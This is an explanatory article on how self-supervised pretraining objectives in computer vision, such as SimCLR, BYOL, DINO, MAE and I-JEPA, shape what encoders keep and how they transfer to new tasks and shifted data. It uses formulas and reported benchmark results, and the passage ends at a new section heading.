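# How the Pretraining Objective of a Self-Supervised Model Affects Transfer to Shifted Data and New Tasks

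## What pretraining, transfer and distribution shift mean

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers are already in the data, such as restoring a hidden part of a photograph or recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. This training is called pretraining. The pretraining objective is the task together with its loss, the number that measures how badly the network is doing at it. The task is useful mainly because the network learns to describe its input while solving it, and a little further training can turn that description into a tumour classifier or a depth estimator. Reusing a pretrained network in this way is called transfer. Its main appeal is lower cost. Wittscher (2026), in *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision*, calls large annotated datasets a major bottleneck, because labels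 are expensive and for some subjects hard to get at all.

The objective affects which properties of an input the description retains. Training a model to give a photograph and its recoloured copy similar descriptions tends to remove colour, while training it to restore pixels has to preserve colour. Losing colour probably does no harm if the later task is telling dogs from cats, but a lot of harm if it is grading fruit.

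### One model, from photographs to a classifier

Meta's image model DINOv3 illustrates the whole sequence. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and used automatic clustering to pick 1.689 billion that cover visual concepts evenly. They added web images resembling those in a few chosen datasets, and some public collections, including ImageNet. ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories and is the field's standard test. The network received the images without category names.

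The model had two parts. The encoder, with 6.7 billion adjustable parameters, turned an image into vectors, which researchers call the representation or the features. The pretraining heads, small networks on top of the encoder, converted those vectors into inputs to the loss. After pretraining, Siméoni and colleagues kept the encoder and dropped the heads. To get a classifier, they froze the encoder (kept its parameters fixed), added one linear layer to its output and trained only that layer on ImageNet's labels. The classifier correctly labels 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images.

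Dropping the layers closest to the loss looks wasteful, since those are the layers that pretraining shaped most directly. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, measured what the practice buys. They trained linear classifiers on the output of successive layers, for several self-supervised methods, and found ImageNet accuracy up to about 30 percentage points higher at the top of the encoder than at the end of the head. In symbols, pretraining fits an encoder $f_\theta$ and a head $f_\phi$ together on the source data. The engineer then deletes $f_\phi$, attaches a new head $s_w$ and, with the encoder's parameters fixed at their pretrained values $\hat\theta$, solves

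$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w L^{\text{target}}\big(s_w(f_{\hat\theta}(X^{\text{target}})),\, Y^{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $X^{\text{target}}$ and $Y^{\text{target}}$ are the inputs and labels of the new task and $L^{\text{target}}$ is its loss.

Bordes and colleagues explain the gap by a mismatch between the two tasks. The head discards information that the invented task doesn't need but the new task may need. One of their experiments supports this fairly directly. They trained an ordinary supervised classifier, with an extra head, on 250 of ImageNet's classes. A linear classifier worked best on the last layer of the head for new photographs of those classes, but on the encoder's output for classes the network had never seen. So the best place to cut the network depends on the target, and always cutting at the same layer is just a convention.

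The same thing happens with objectives that restore pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced MAE, which hides 75% of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The discarded head is a decoder, a small network that predicts the pixels from the encoder's output. With a one-block decoder, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, and with eight blocks it reached 73.5%. They argue that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder takes on that work and leaves the encoder's output more abstract.

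### Patch tokens and the class token

DINOv3 and MAE both use a vision transformer as encoder, and a vision transformer outputs many vectors per image. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the design. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ of them: 196 for a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches. A linear map $E$ turns each patch $x^i$ into a vector. The network then puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the sequence and adds position information:

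$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, and in each block every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others. The output is $N$ patch tokens, each of which corresponds to a location in the image, and one class token, which has no location and can serve as a summary of the whole image.

The name "class token" is slightly misleading for self-supervised models. In the original model, training on labels made the token a summary useful for classification. Self-supervised training uses no labels, and *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) points out that in DINO, DINOv3's ancestor, the token corresponds to no literal class. The token's content depends on the loss. DINOv3's loss has one term for the whole image and another for individual patches. MAE's loss covers only the pixels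 of the hidden patches, so no part of it acts directly on the class token.

This has a large effect on measured quality. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), a linear classifier works well on joint-embedding models, which match two views of an image, but underestimates masked models, whose useful information is spread over the patches. Results can also diverge within a single model. During DINOv3's long training, Siméoni and colleagues saw classification from the class token improve steadily while segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel) from the patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps. The classification results alone would not have revealed this decline, which they repaired by adding a further loss term.

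### The same labels on changed data, or a new task

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers call the new data out-of-distribution, or OOD. For example, the DINOv3 classifier was trained on photographs, but it can also be tested on drawings. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The labels keep their meaning and only the look of the input changes. When Siméoni and colleagues applied their linear layer to the sketches without retraining it, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 71.3%.

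*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model has to decide whether a small square of a stained lymph-node slide contains tumour. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set holds 302,436 squares from three hospitals and the OOD test set holds 85,054 from another hospital. What counts as a tumour is the same in every hospital, but laboratories stain their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that staining is the main source of variation. Koh and colleagues formalise this by giving each domain $d$, here a hospital, its own distribution $P_d$ over inputs and labels. Training data come from one mixture of domains, $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and test data from another. When the two mixtures share no domain, as with the hospitals, the problem is called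 domain generalisation. When the domains are the same and only their proportions change, it is called subpopulation shift, and the usual measure is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

A new task requires a different output from the model, even if the images look ordinary. For example, DINOv3 was not pretrained to predict distance from the camera, but Siméoni and colleagues trained a single linear layer to predict it from the frozen patch tokens. The root mean square error was 0.309 metres on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. A new task means the user needs labels to train a new head, whereas a classifier that moves from photographs to sketches can in principle keep its old one. Many real projects involve both a new task and shifted data.

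A pretrained model has two sets of training data, the unlabelled pretraining images and the labelled examples for the head, and a shift can be relative to either. Wittscher uses "domain gap" for the distance between the pretraining data and the downstream data, and distinguishes pretraining on the target dataset itself, on other data from the same domain, and on data from a different context altogether. DINOv3 was pretrained on images from Instagram, where people post drawings, so sketches were probably not new to its encoder, though they were new to the linear layer. A fall in accuracy on sketches may come from either part, and a single score doesn't show which.

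### Ways to reuse an encoder

The simplest method is a linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on its output. What the score means depends on where the layer's training data come from and which vectors it reads. In the usual transfer protocol, as described in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder is pretrained on a large dataset, then the probe is trained on a second dataset and tested on held-out examples from it. The sketch test above instead trains the probe on photographs and tests it on sketches. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), the small model's probe reads the class tokens of the last four blocks, joined end to end, while the probe for the next size up reads the class token joined to the average patch token. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised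 Representation Learning* (2026) reports separate results for the class token and the average patch token, which is more informative.

An attentive probe also leaves the encoder frozen, but learns which patches to read. The version in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) computes a weighted average of the patch tokens $p_i$, with several "heads" $h$ working side by side:

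$$\hat{p}_h = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(q_h^\top W_h^k p_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(q_h^\top W_h^k p_j)}\, W_h^v p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of patches, and training adjusts the query $q_h$ and the matrices $W_h^k$ and $W_h^v$. The concatenated results feed a linear classifier. For tokens of length $d$, the pooling step adds $2d^2 + d$ parameters. That is about 2.1 million when $d$ is 1,024, under 1% of the parameters in the standard "Large" vision transformer. In *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022), masked models scored much higher with a probe of this type than with a linear one. But the label covers heads of very different strength. For video classification, Siméoni and colleagues use it for a four-layer transformer, which can learn a good deal by itself.

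The nearest-neighbour test, or k-NN, involves no training. For each test image, it finds the $k$ labelled images whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to the test image's and takes a majority vote among their labels, typically with $k$ at 10 or 20. This shows whether images of the same category already have similar representations. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) also uses nearest neighbours among patch tokens to match parts of objects between images, and uses the class token for classification.

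Fine-tuning continues training the encoder on the labelled target task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues remove the old head, attach a new linear layer with all its weights at zero, and train the whole network. Partial fine-tuning updates only the last few blocks. For one MAE encoder, He and colleagues report 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe, 81.0% with one block fine-tuned and 84.9% with everything fine-tuned. The same architecture trained from random parameters on the same labels reached 82.5%, a useful baseline because it shows what pretraining contributed. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) also uses this baseline, comparing training from scratch with linear probing, attentive probing and fine-tuning for an encoder of spectra.

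In few-shot use, only a handful of labelled examples are available. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measure few-shot performance without iterative training. They encode the labelled images with the frozen encoder, collect the representations as rows of a matrix $Z$ and the labels as rows of $+1$ and $-1$ in a matrix $Y$, and solve a regularised least-squares problem exactly: $W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$, where $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. They also use VTAB, a suite of 19 varied tasks with 1,000 training examples each, but there they fine-tune the encoder, so having few labels does not imply that the encoder is frozen.

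### Coping with a shift is different from detecting one

Two literatures use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD), and search results mix them. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car trained in sunny weather. The system should still recognise a car in snow, which is OOD generalisation, the subject here. If a deer appears and "deer" is not among the categories it was trained on, the system should decline to classify it, which is OOD detection.

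Results on detecting unfamiliar images do not carry over to classifying shifted ones. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared masked image modelling with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a model to represent views of the same image similarly and different images differently. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. With the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the masked model averaged 97.0% and MoCo v3 75.8%. These scores do not show that masked models are robust to shift, because a detector benefits when unfamiliar images are represented far from familiar ones, whereas a classifier facing sketches benefits when a drawn dog is represented near a photographed dog. The masked model also needed a lot of labelled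 training to reach its score. With pretraining alone, it averaged 62.2% when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and 51.1%, practically chance, when a 30-category subset of ImageNet was.

### Which objective, by which test, for which target

Which objective transfers best depends on the test and on the target. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained MAE and the DINOv3 method on the same ImageNet images with the same size of encoder. The DINOv3 encoder scored 82.2% with nearest neighbours and 83.4% with a linear probe, while the MAE encoder scored 31.4% and 60.3%. Their MAE run was short, about 160 passes over the data against 800 for the 73.5% above, so these scores understate what MAE can do, but the two tests of the same encoder still differ by 29 points. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. He and colleagues found that MoCo v3 beat MAE with a linear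 probe but fell behind it when they fine-tuned one or more blocks.

The ranking of two models can also reverse when the target task changes. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, PEcore, an encoder trained on images paired with text, slightly beats DINOv3 on ImageNet (89.3% to 88.4%) and on the sketches (71.9% to 71.3%). On indoor depth, however, its error is nearly twice as large (0.590 metres against 0.309). The two models also differ in size and training data, so these results can't be attributed to the objective alone. Most comparisons of ready-made models have the same problem.

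Researchers often choose a pretrained model without carefully comparing the alternatives. *PoseBench* (2026) notes that most methods for estimating the position and orientation of unfamiliar objects pick the pretrained model, layer and model size by convention or after a brief check. *LoFi RADIO* (2026), which graded image artefacts in low-field brain scans of newborns, concluded that the best pretrained model for the task could not be reliably predicted, and so compared all ten candidates, with their weights frozen, on the same test. This procedure is sound when labelled target examples are available and the list of candidates is short.

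## How the main pretraining objectives work

When there are too many candidate models to test on the target task, or no labels to test them with, choosing one depends on knowing which information each objective makes an encoder keep. Most objectives belong to one of three families. Joint-embedding objectives train the network to give two views of an image similar representations. Masked reconstruction hides part of an image and trains the network to restore the pixels. Latent prediction also hides part of the image, but the network predicts a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Some of the strongest models, such as DINOv2, combine objectives from more than one family.

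### Contrastive learning

Besides making views agree, a contrastive objective pushes apart the representations of different images. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR, the usual textbook case. Each training step starts with a batch of $N$ images. The program makes two views of every image, each time cropping a random part and resizing it, shifting the colours at random and blurring the result. The encoder, here a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, turns a view into a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers. The projector, a small network with one hidden layer, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

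$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a positive constant called the temperature, and the sum covers the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. Views $i$ and $j$ form the positive pair, and the remaining $2(N-1)$ views are the negatives. The formula is the ordinary classification loss for a task in which the network has to pick out view $j$ from all the other views. Losses of this form go by the name InfoNCE.

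Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and 0.3 to two negatives. At temperature 0.1, the exponentials are $e^{9} \approx 8103$, $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ and $e^{3} \approx 20.1$. The partner's term makes up 99.7% of the sum, so the loss is about 0.003 and this example barely changes the network. At temperature 0.5, the exponentials are $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$. The partner's share falls to 67% and the loss rises to about 0.41, so training keeps pulling the pair together.

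The temperature also affects how strongly the gradient pushes a view away from each negative, because the push is proportional to that negative's exponential. In the example, the negative at 0.3 gets 88% of the push at temperature 0.1 and only 60% at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the partner. Chen and colleagues got their best ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, 64.4%, at temperature 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

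Higher accuracy on the pretraining task did not guarantee better features. The network picked the right partner 90.5% of the time at temperature 0.05 and 87.8% at 0.1, but its probe accuracy was lower at 0.05. When Chen and colleagues stopped scaling the vectors to unit length, the network picked the right partner about 92% of the time, but probe accuracy fell to 57%.

Part of the reason is probably that the task has shortcuts. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and a colour histogram alone is enough to match them. SimCLR distorts colours to prevent this. Stronger distortion raised its linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. A contrastive loss has no information about what matters in an image apart from the augmentations, so they largely determine what the encoder keeps.

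The projector softens this effect. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect which alteration an image had undergone, using either $h$ or the projector's output. When the pretraining augmentations included rotations, the classifiers identified the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from $h$ and 25.6% from the projector's output, where guessing gives 25%. For added noise, accuracy was 99.5% from $h$ and 59.6% from the projector's output, where guessing gives 50%. Keeping $h$ therefore preserves much of the information that the loss trains the network to discard.

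### Preventing collapse

A joint-embedding loss without negatives has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every image. Any two views then agree perfectly, but the representation is useless. InfoNCE rules out collapse because identical outputs make every similarity equal to 1, so the network can only guess which view matches. The loss is then $\log(2N-1)$, about 9 for SimCLR's usual batch of $N = 4{,}096$ images.

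SimCLR, however, needs a large batch to supply enough negatives. Scardecchia explains that the original MoCo, an earlier contrastive method, instead keeps a queue of negatives and encodes them with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) asked in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* whether negatives are necessary. They started from an experiment in which they trained one network to predict the outputs of another with random parameters. With a linear probe on ImageNet, the random network scored 1.4% and the trained network scored 18.8%, so predicting a bad representation can produce a better one.

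Their method, BYOL, turns this into a continuous process. An online network consists of an encoder, a projector and an additional small network called the predictor, $q$. A target network has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. The online network receives one view and the target network the other, and the loss is

$$L = 2 - 2\cos\big(q(z_{\text{online}}),\, z_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Gradient descent updates only the online network's parameters $\theta$, because a stop-gradient blocks the gradient on the target side. After each step, the target's parameters $\xi$ move slightly towards the online ones, $\xi \leftarrow m\xi + (1-m)\theta$, where $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training.

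BYOL's loss does not rule out a constant output, so the model could collapse. Grill and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the model. With both the predictor and the slowly moving target, the probe reached 72.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 0.2% without the predictor and to 0.3% when the target was an up-to-date copy of the online network, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

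Grill and colleagues' hypothesis assumes an optimal predictor, which outputs the average target vector for a given online vector. The remaining loss is then the variance of the target that the online vector doesn't explain. Discarding information from the online vector can't reduce that variance, so gradient descent doesn't push it towards a constant. A constant target would reduce the variance, but the gradient never reaches the target. One good piece of evidence for the hypothesis is that when they raised the predictor's learning rate, which keeps it closer to optimal, they could remove the slow target and still reach 66.5% accuracy. According to Scardecchia, experiments with a later method, SimSiam, confirmed that training can avoid collapse without a slow target as long as it keeps the stop-gradient. The slow target mainly makes training steadier and features better.

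BYOL also depends less than SimCLR on the choice of augmentations. Removing colour distortion lowered BYOL's probe accuracy by 9.1 points and SimCLR's by 22.2. Grill and colleagues suggest that, without this distortion, a contrastive network can tell images apart by colour alone and need not learn other features, whereas BYOL's online network benefits from any feature that helps it predict the target.

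DINO has a slowly updated teacher too, but no predictor. As Scardecchia describes it, the program cuts two large crops and several small ones from an image. The student network processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones, so the student has to infer from a detail what the teacher computes from most of the scene. Each network outputs a long list of scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities:

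$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - C}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad P_s(x') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s(x')}{\tau_s}\right)$$

$$L = -\sum_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}}\ \sum_{x' \neq x} P_t(x)^\top \log P_s(x')$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the large crops, $x'$ runs over all crops, and $C$ is a running average of the teacher's scores. The output could collapse so that the same score is always highest or all scores are always equal. Subtracting $C$, called centring, discourages the first kind of collapse but encourages the second. A low teacher temperature $\tau_t$, called sharpening, has the opposite effect, so DINO needs both.

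VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation, writes the requirement into the loss instead. It has much the same encoder and projector layout as SimCLR, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes. To the squared distance between the two views' vectors it adds a variance penalty,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^{j}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

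where $z^j$ is the $j$-th of the vector's $d$ numbers, the variance is over the batch and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the output is the same for every image, the variance is zero and the penalty is at its maximum. An encoder could still satisfy this term by making all $d$ numbers copies of one another, a partial failure related to what researchers call dimensional collapse. VICReg therefore also penalises the covariance between different numbers.

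In Scardecchia's compilation of published results, linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 encoder are 69.1% for SimCLR, 73.2% for VICReg, 74.4% for BYOL and 75.3% for DINO. These figures don't rank the ways of preventing collapse, because the methods differ in other respects too. For example, DINO uses many small crops, which improve other methods as well.

### Masked reconstruction

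MAE removes 147 of an image's 196 patches at random and runs the encoder on the 49 that remain. A small decoder then receives the 49 encoded patches and, for each missing one, a copy of a single learned vector called the mask token, with position information added. For every patch it outputs 768 numbers, the red, green and blue values of 16 × 16 pixels. The loss is the squared error on the set $M$ of hidden patches:

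$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert_2^2$$

The targets are fixed pixels, so a constant output would leave a large error, and collapse isn't a concern.

He and colleagues hide so much of the image because neighbouring patches resemble each other. With only a few patches missing, the network could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures, without learning to recognise the objects. Text is less redundant, and BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, typically hides only 15% of them. MAE's linear-probe accuracy rose from 54.6% to 73.5% as the hidden share grew to 75%. Its fine-tuned accuracy depended much less on the hidden share, and any share between 40% and 80% worked well.

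When the encoder processed the mask tokens rather than leaving them out, probe accuracy fell to 59.6% and training took 42.4 hours instead of 15.4. He and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a mismatch between pretraining, when most of the encoder's input was mask tokens, and later use, when none of it is.

MAE relies much less than SimCLR on a good choice of augmentations. Its fine-tuned accuracy fell only from 84.9% with random crops to 84.0% with no augmentation, though its linear-probe accuracy fell more, from 73.5% to 65.7%. Adding colour changes to the crops slightly lowered both scores. MAE's lower reliance on augmentations is an advantage for data where nobody knows which alterations are harmless.

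The weakness of this objective is its target, the pixel values of the hidden patches. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of everything that could plausibly be in a patch, which for fine texture is a blur. The loss also weights every hidden pixel equally, whether it belongs to an animal or to the grass behind it. A partial remedy is to subtract each patch's mean and divide by its standard deviation before computing the error, which raised fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4%.

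### Latent prediction

Latent prediction keeps the masking and changes the target. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which uses no colour changes or other hand-made views. One training step goes as follows:

- The target encoder processes the whole image and outputs one vector per patch. The program picks four rectangular target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and takes the vectors at those positions as targets.
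- The program picks a large context block covering 85% to 100% of the image and cuts out everything that overlaps the targets. On average, about a quarter of the patches remain, and the context encoder processes only those.
- The predictor, a narrow vision transformer, receives the context encoder's output and mask tokens for the positions of one target block. It outputs a predicted vector for each patch in the block, and repeats this for the other three.

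The loss is the average squared distance between predicted vectors $\hat{s}$ and target vectors $s$ over the $M = 4$ blocks $B_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert_2^2$$

Unlike pixels, these targets come from a network that changes during training, so collapse is possible again. Like BYOL, I-JEPA prevents it by updating only the context encoder and the predictor with gradient descent, while the target encoder's parameters are a moving average of the context encoder's. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a review of this family, describes this asymmetry between the two branches as central to preventing collapse.

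The argument for predicting vectors is that the target encoder can leave out unpredictable pixel detail. The I-JEPA paper tests this by training one version of the model to predict pixels and another to predict the target encoder's output, then training linear probes on each with 1% of ImageNet's labels. The pixel version scored 40.7% and the latent version 66.9%. That gap overstates the difference between pixel and latent prediction, because the pixel version was I-JEPA with a changed loss, not a tuned MAE. With the same labels, and the better of fine-tuning or probing for each model, an MAE of the same size reached 67.1% and I-JEPA 69.4%. Computing the targets makes each I-JEPA iteration about 7% slower than MAE's, but I-JEPA converges in roughly a fifth of the iterations.

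The team also trained a separate generative model to turn the predictor's output back into pictures. Whatever stays the same across several pictures generated from the same output must be in that output. Object parts and their poses, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, stayed the same, while precise low-level detail and the background varied. This is probably good for recognising objects, but may not be for tasks that depend on the background.

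The shape of the hidden region has a large effect, and I-JEPA does better with contiguous blocks than with scattered patches, the reverse of MAE. I-JEPA's probe on 1% of the labels scored 17.6% with random scattered patches as targets, against 54.2% with the four blocks. Yamada and Tsai (2026), in *PhiJEPA*, found the same with a simplified I-JEPA, whose ImageNet probe fell from 72.1% to 50.2% when they replaced a contiguous target block with the same number of scattered patches. With 75% of the image hidden, MAE scored 73.5% using random patches and 63.9% using large blocks. Scattered targets probably work badly for I-JEPA because its target encoder processes the whole image, so each target vector contains information about its surroundings. An isolated hidden patch is then easy to guess from the visible ones next to it.

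Yamada and Tsai's own addition reintroduces image alterations. They alter the student's input with colour distortion, blur or noise, predict the teacher's vectors for a differently distorted copy, and then map that prediction to the teacher's vectors for the clean image. Linear segmentation on PASCAL VOC rose from 66.2 to 69.2 mIoU (the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100). Distorting only the input and predicting the clean vectors directly gave 65.4, slightly worse than no distortion. They also describe LeJEPA, which replaces the teacher and the stop-gradient with a penalty on how the representations are distributed.

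### Objectives that mix the families

iBOT adds a masked term to DINO. Scardecchia describes how the student receives views with some patches hidden while the teacher receives the same views complete. One loss term matches the class tokens of different views, as in DINO. The other matches, within a view, the student's output at each hidden patch to the teacher's output at the same patch. The targets are the teacher's softmax probabilities, so this is latent prediction and the network restores no pixels. With the same architecture and data, the masked term gave small but consistent gains over DINO in classification, detection, segmentation and depth estimation.

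DINOv2 keeps both terms of iBOT's objective, including masked prediction, but gives them separate heads. It replaces centring with Sinkhorn-Knopp normalisation, which spreads the images of a batch evenly over the output scores. It also adds the KoLeo penalty, which spreads the representations of a batch evenly over a sphere. Training ends with a short phase at higher image resolution.

DINOv2 combines view matching with latent prediction, but papers often list it as a joint-embedding or contrastive method. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) places it among the contrastive-style methods, although the paper's table of training settings gives its loss as contrastive plus masked image modelling. Comparisons between DINOv2 and MAE therefore test this mixture against pure pixel reconstruction, usually on different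 training data as well, so a better result for DINOv2 is not evidence that matching views works better than masking.

Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, combined a contrastive loss with pixel reconstruction. Their method, CAN, makes two views of each image, adds random noise to both and hides half of the patches in each. The encoder processes the visible patches. Their average, after a projector, enters an InfoNCE loss against the other images in the batch. A decoder restores the pixels of the hidden patches and, for the visible patches, predicts the noise. The total is a weighted sum,

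$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1$$

The noise term costs almost nothing, because MAE's decoder already produces outputs for the visible patches and throws them away.

Mishra and colleagues pretrained a large vision transformer with CAN, SimCLR and MAE on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million uncurated images. With a linear probe on ImageNet, CAN reached 75.4%, SimCLR 73.4% and MAE 64.1%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they reached 86.1%, 85.5% and 85.4%, so CAN's combined objective mostly helps when the encoder stays frozen. SimCLR also needed 70% more computation than CAN because it processes both views in full. The noise term contributes little. In a smaller experiment, CAN scored 67.9% without noise, 68.6% with noise added to the input but no noise prediction, and 68.9%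 with the full method.

### What contrastive and masked pretraining produce

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal behaviour of encoders from both families. It mainly compares two vision transformers of the same size pretrained on ImageNet, one with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM, which restores the pixels of hidden patches using a very shallow decoder. Checks of attention behaviour in DINO and MAE gave consistent results.

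They first measured attention distance, the average distance in pixels between a patch and the patches from which it takes information, weighted by how much it takes. In the later layers it was much larger for MoCo v3, whose attention covers whole objects, while SimMIM's stays close to each patch. But MoCo v3's attention was also nearly the same for every patch. Wherever the patch was, the late layers attended to the same outline of the main object. Park and colleagues put a number on this with the normalised mutual information between the position $q$ of the patch that is collecting information and the position $k$ of the patch that supplies it,

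$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. A low value means that a patch's attention hardly depends on where the patch is. In the later layers, MoCo v3 scored far lower than SimMIM.

If every patch collects the same information, each layer adds nearly the same vector to all of them. This moves whole images apart, which is what a linear probe needs, but leaves the patches of one image hard to tell apart, which hurts detection and segmentation. Such uniform attention would also explain why the contrastive models gained less from size, since extra attention heads and layers mostly repeated existing ones. Park and colleagues found that contrastive models did better after fine-tuning in small networks, while masked models did better in large networks and in object detection. Restricting attention to a local area lowered linear-probe accuracy and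 raised fine-tuned accuracy, which supports the link to attention. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves that, for an assumed distribution of images, masked reconstruction learns diverse attention patterns and contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

Park and colleagues next tested whether the encoders rely on shape or on texture. On Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with altered textures, linear probes on MoCo v3 relied more on shape than those on SimMIM or on a supervised network. Adding fine-grained noise to ordinary photographs also reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. If this holds in general, it is important for transfer, because a change of camera, scanner or drawing style often alters texture but not shape.

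It holds only in part. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also found that MAE was less biased towards shape than MoCo v3, but both were more shape-biased than a supervised network, and the masked models became more biased towards texture the longer they trained. A variant of MAE designed to tolerate occlusion, without comparing one image with another, was about as shape-biased as MoCo v3, so a contrastive loss isn't the only way to produce that level of shape bias.

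Contrastive training does not reliably make a model favour shape over texture. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) tested convolutional networks on images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. SimCLR classified by texture in 58% to 61% of cases, about as often as one of the supervised networks, and most other self-supervised models were more biased towards texture. These results agree with earlier work in which augmentations affected shape bias more than the architecture or the objective did. The rule that contrastive models learn shape and masked models learn texture is therefore a reasonable first guess for vision transformers trained with strong colour distortion, but a weak one for other models. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) also found that the features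 of reconstruction-based transformers are non-trivially similar to those of contrastive ones.

The two families also build useful features at different depths. When Park and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer, SimMIM scored higher in the early layers and MoCo v3 in the late ones. MoCo v3 improved steadily with depth, while SimMIM got worse near the end, probably because its decoder is shallow, an effect He and colleagues also saw with MAE. If a masked model has a shallow decoder, it is therefore worth probing a middle layer before concluding that its features are poor, though even SimMIM's best layer scored below MoCo v3's best.

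This division of labour suggests that one network can be trained on both losses. Park and colleagues trained on the sum $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{masked}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$ and found that some mixtures beat either loss alone on ImageNet, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the early layers behaved like those of the masked model, with local attention and fine detail, and the late layers behaved like those of the contrastive model.

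## Choosing by how strong the irrelevant variation is

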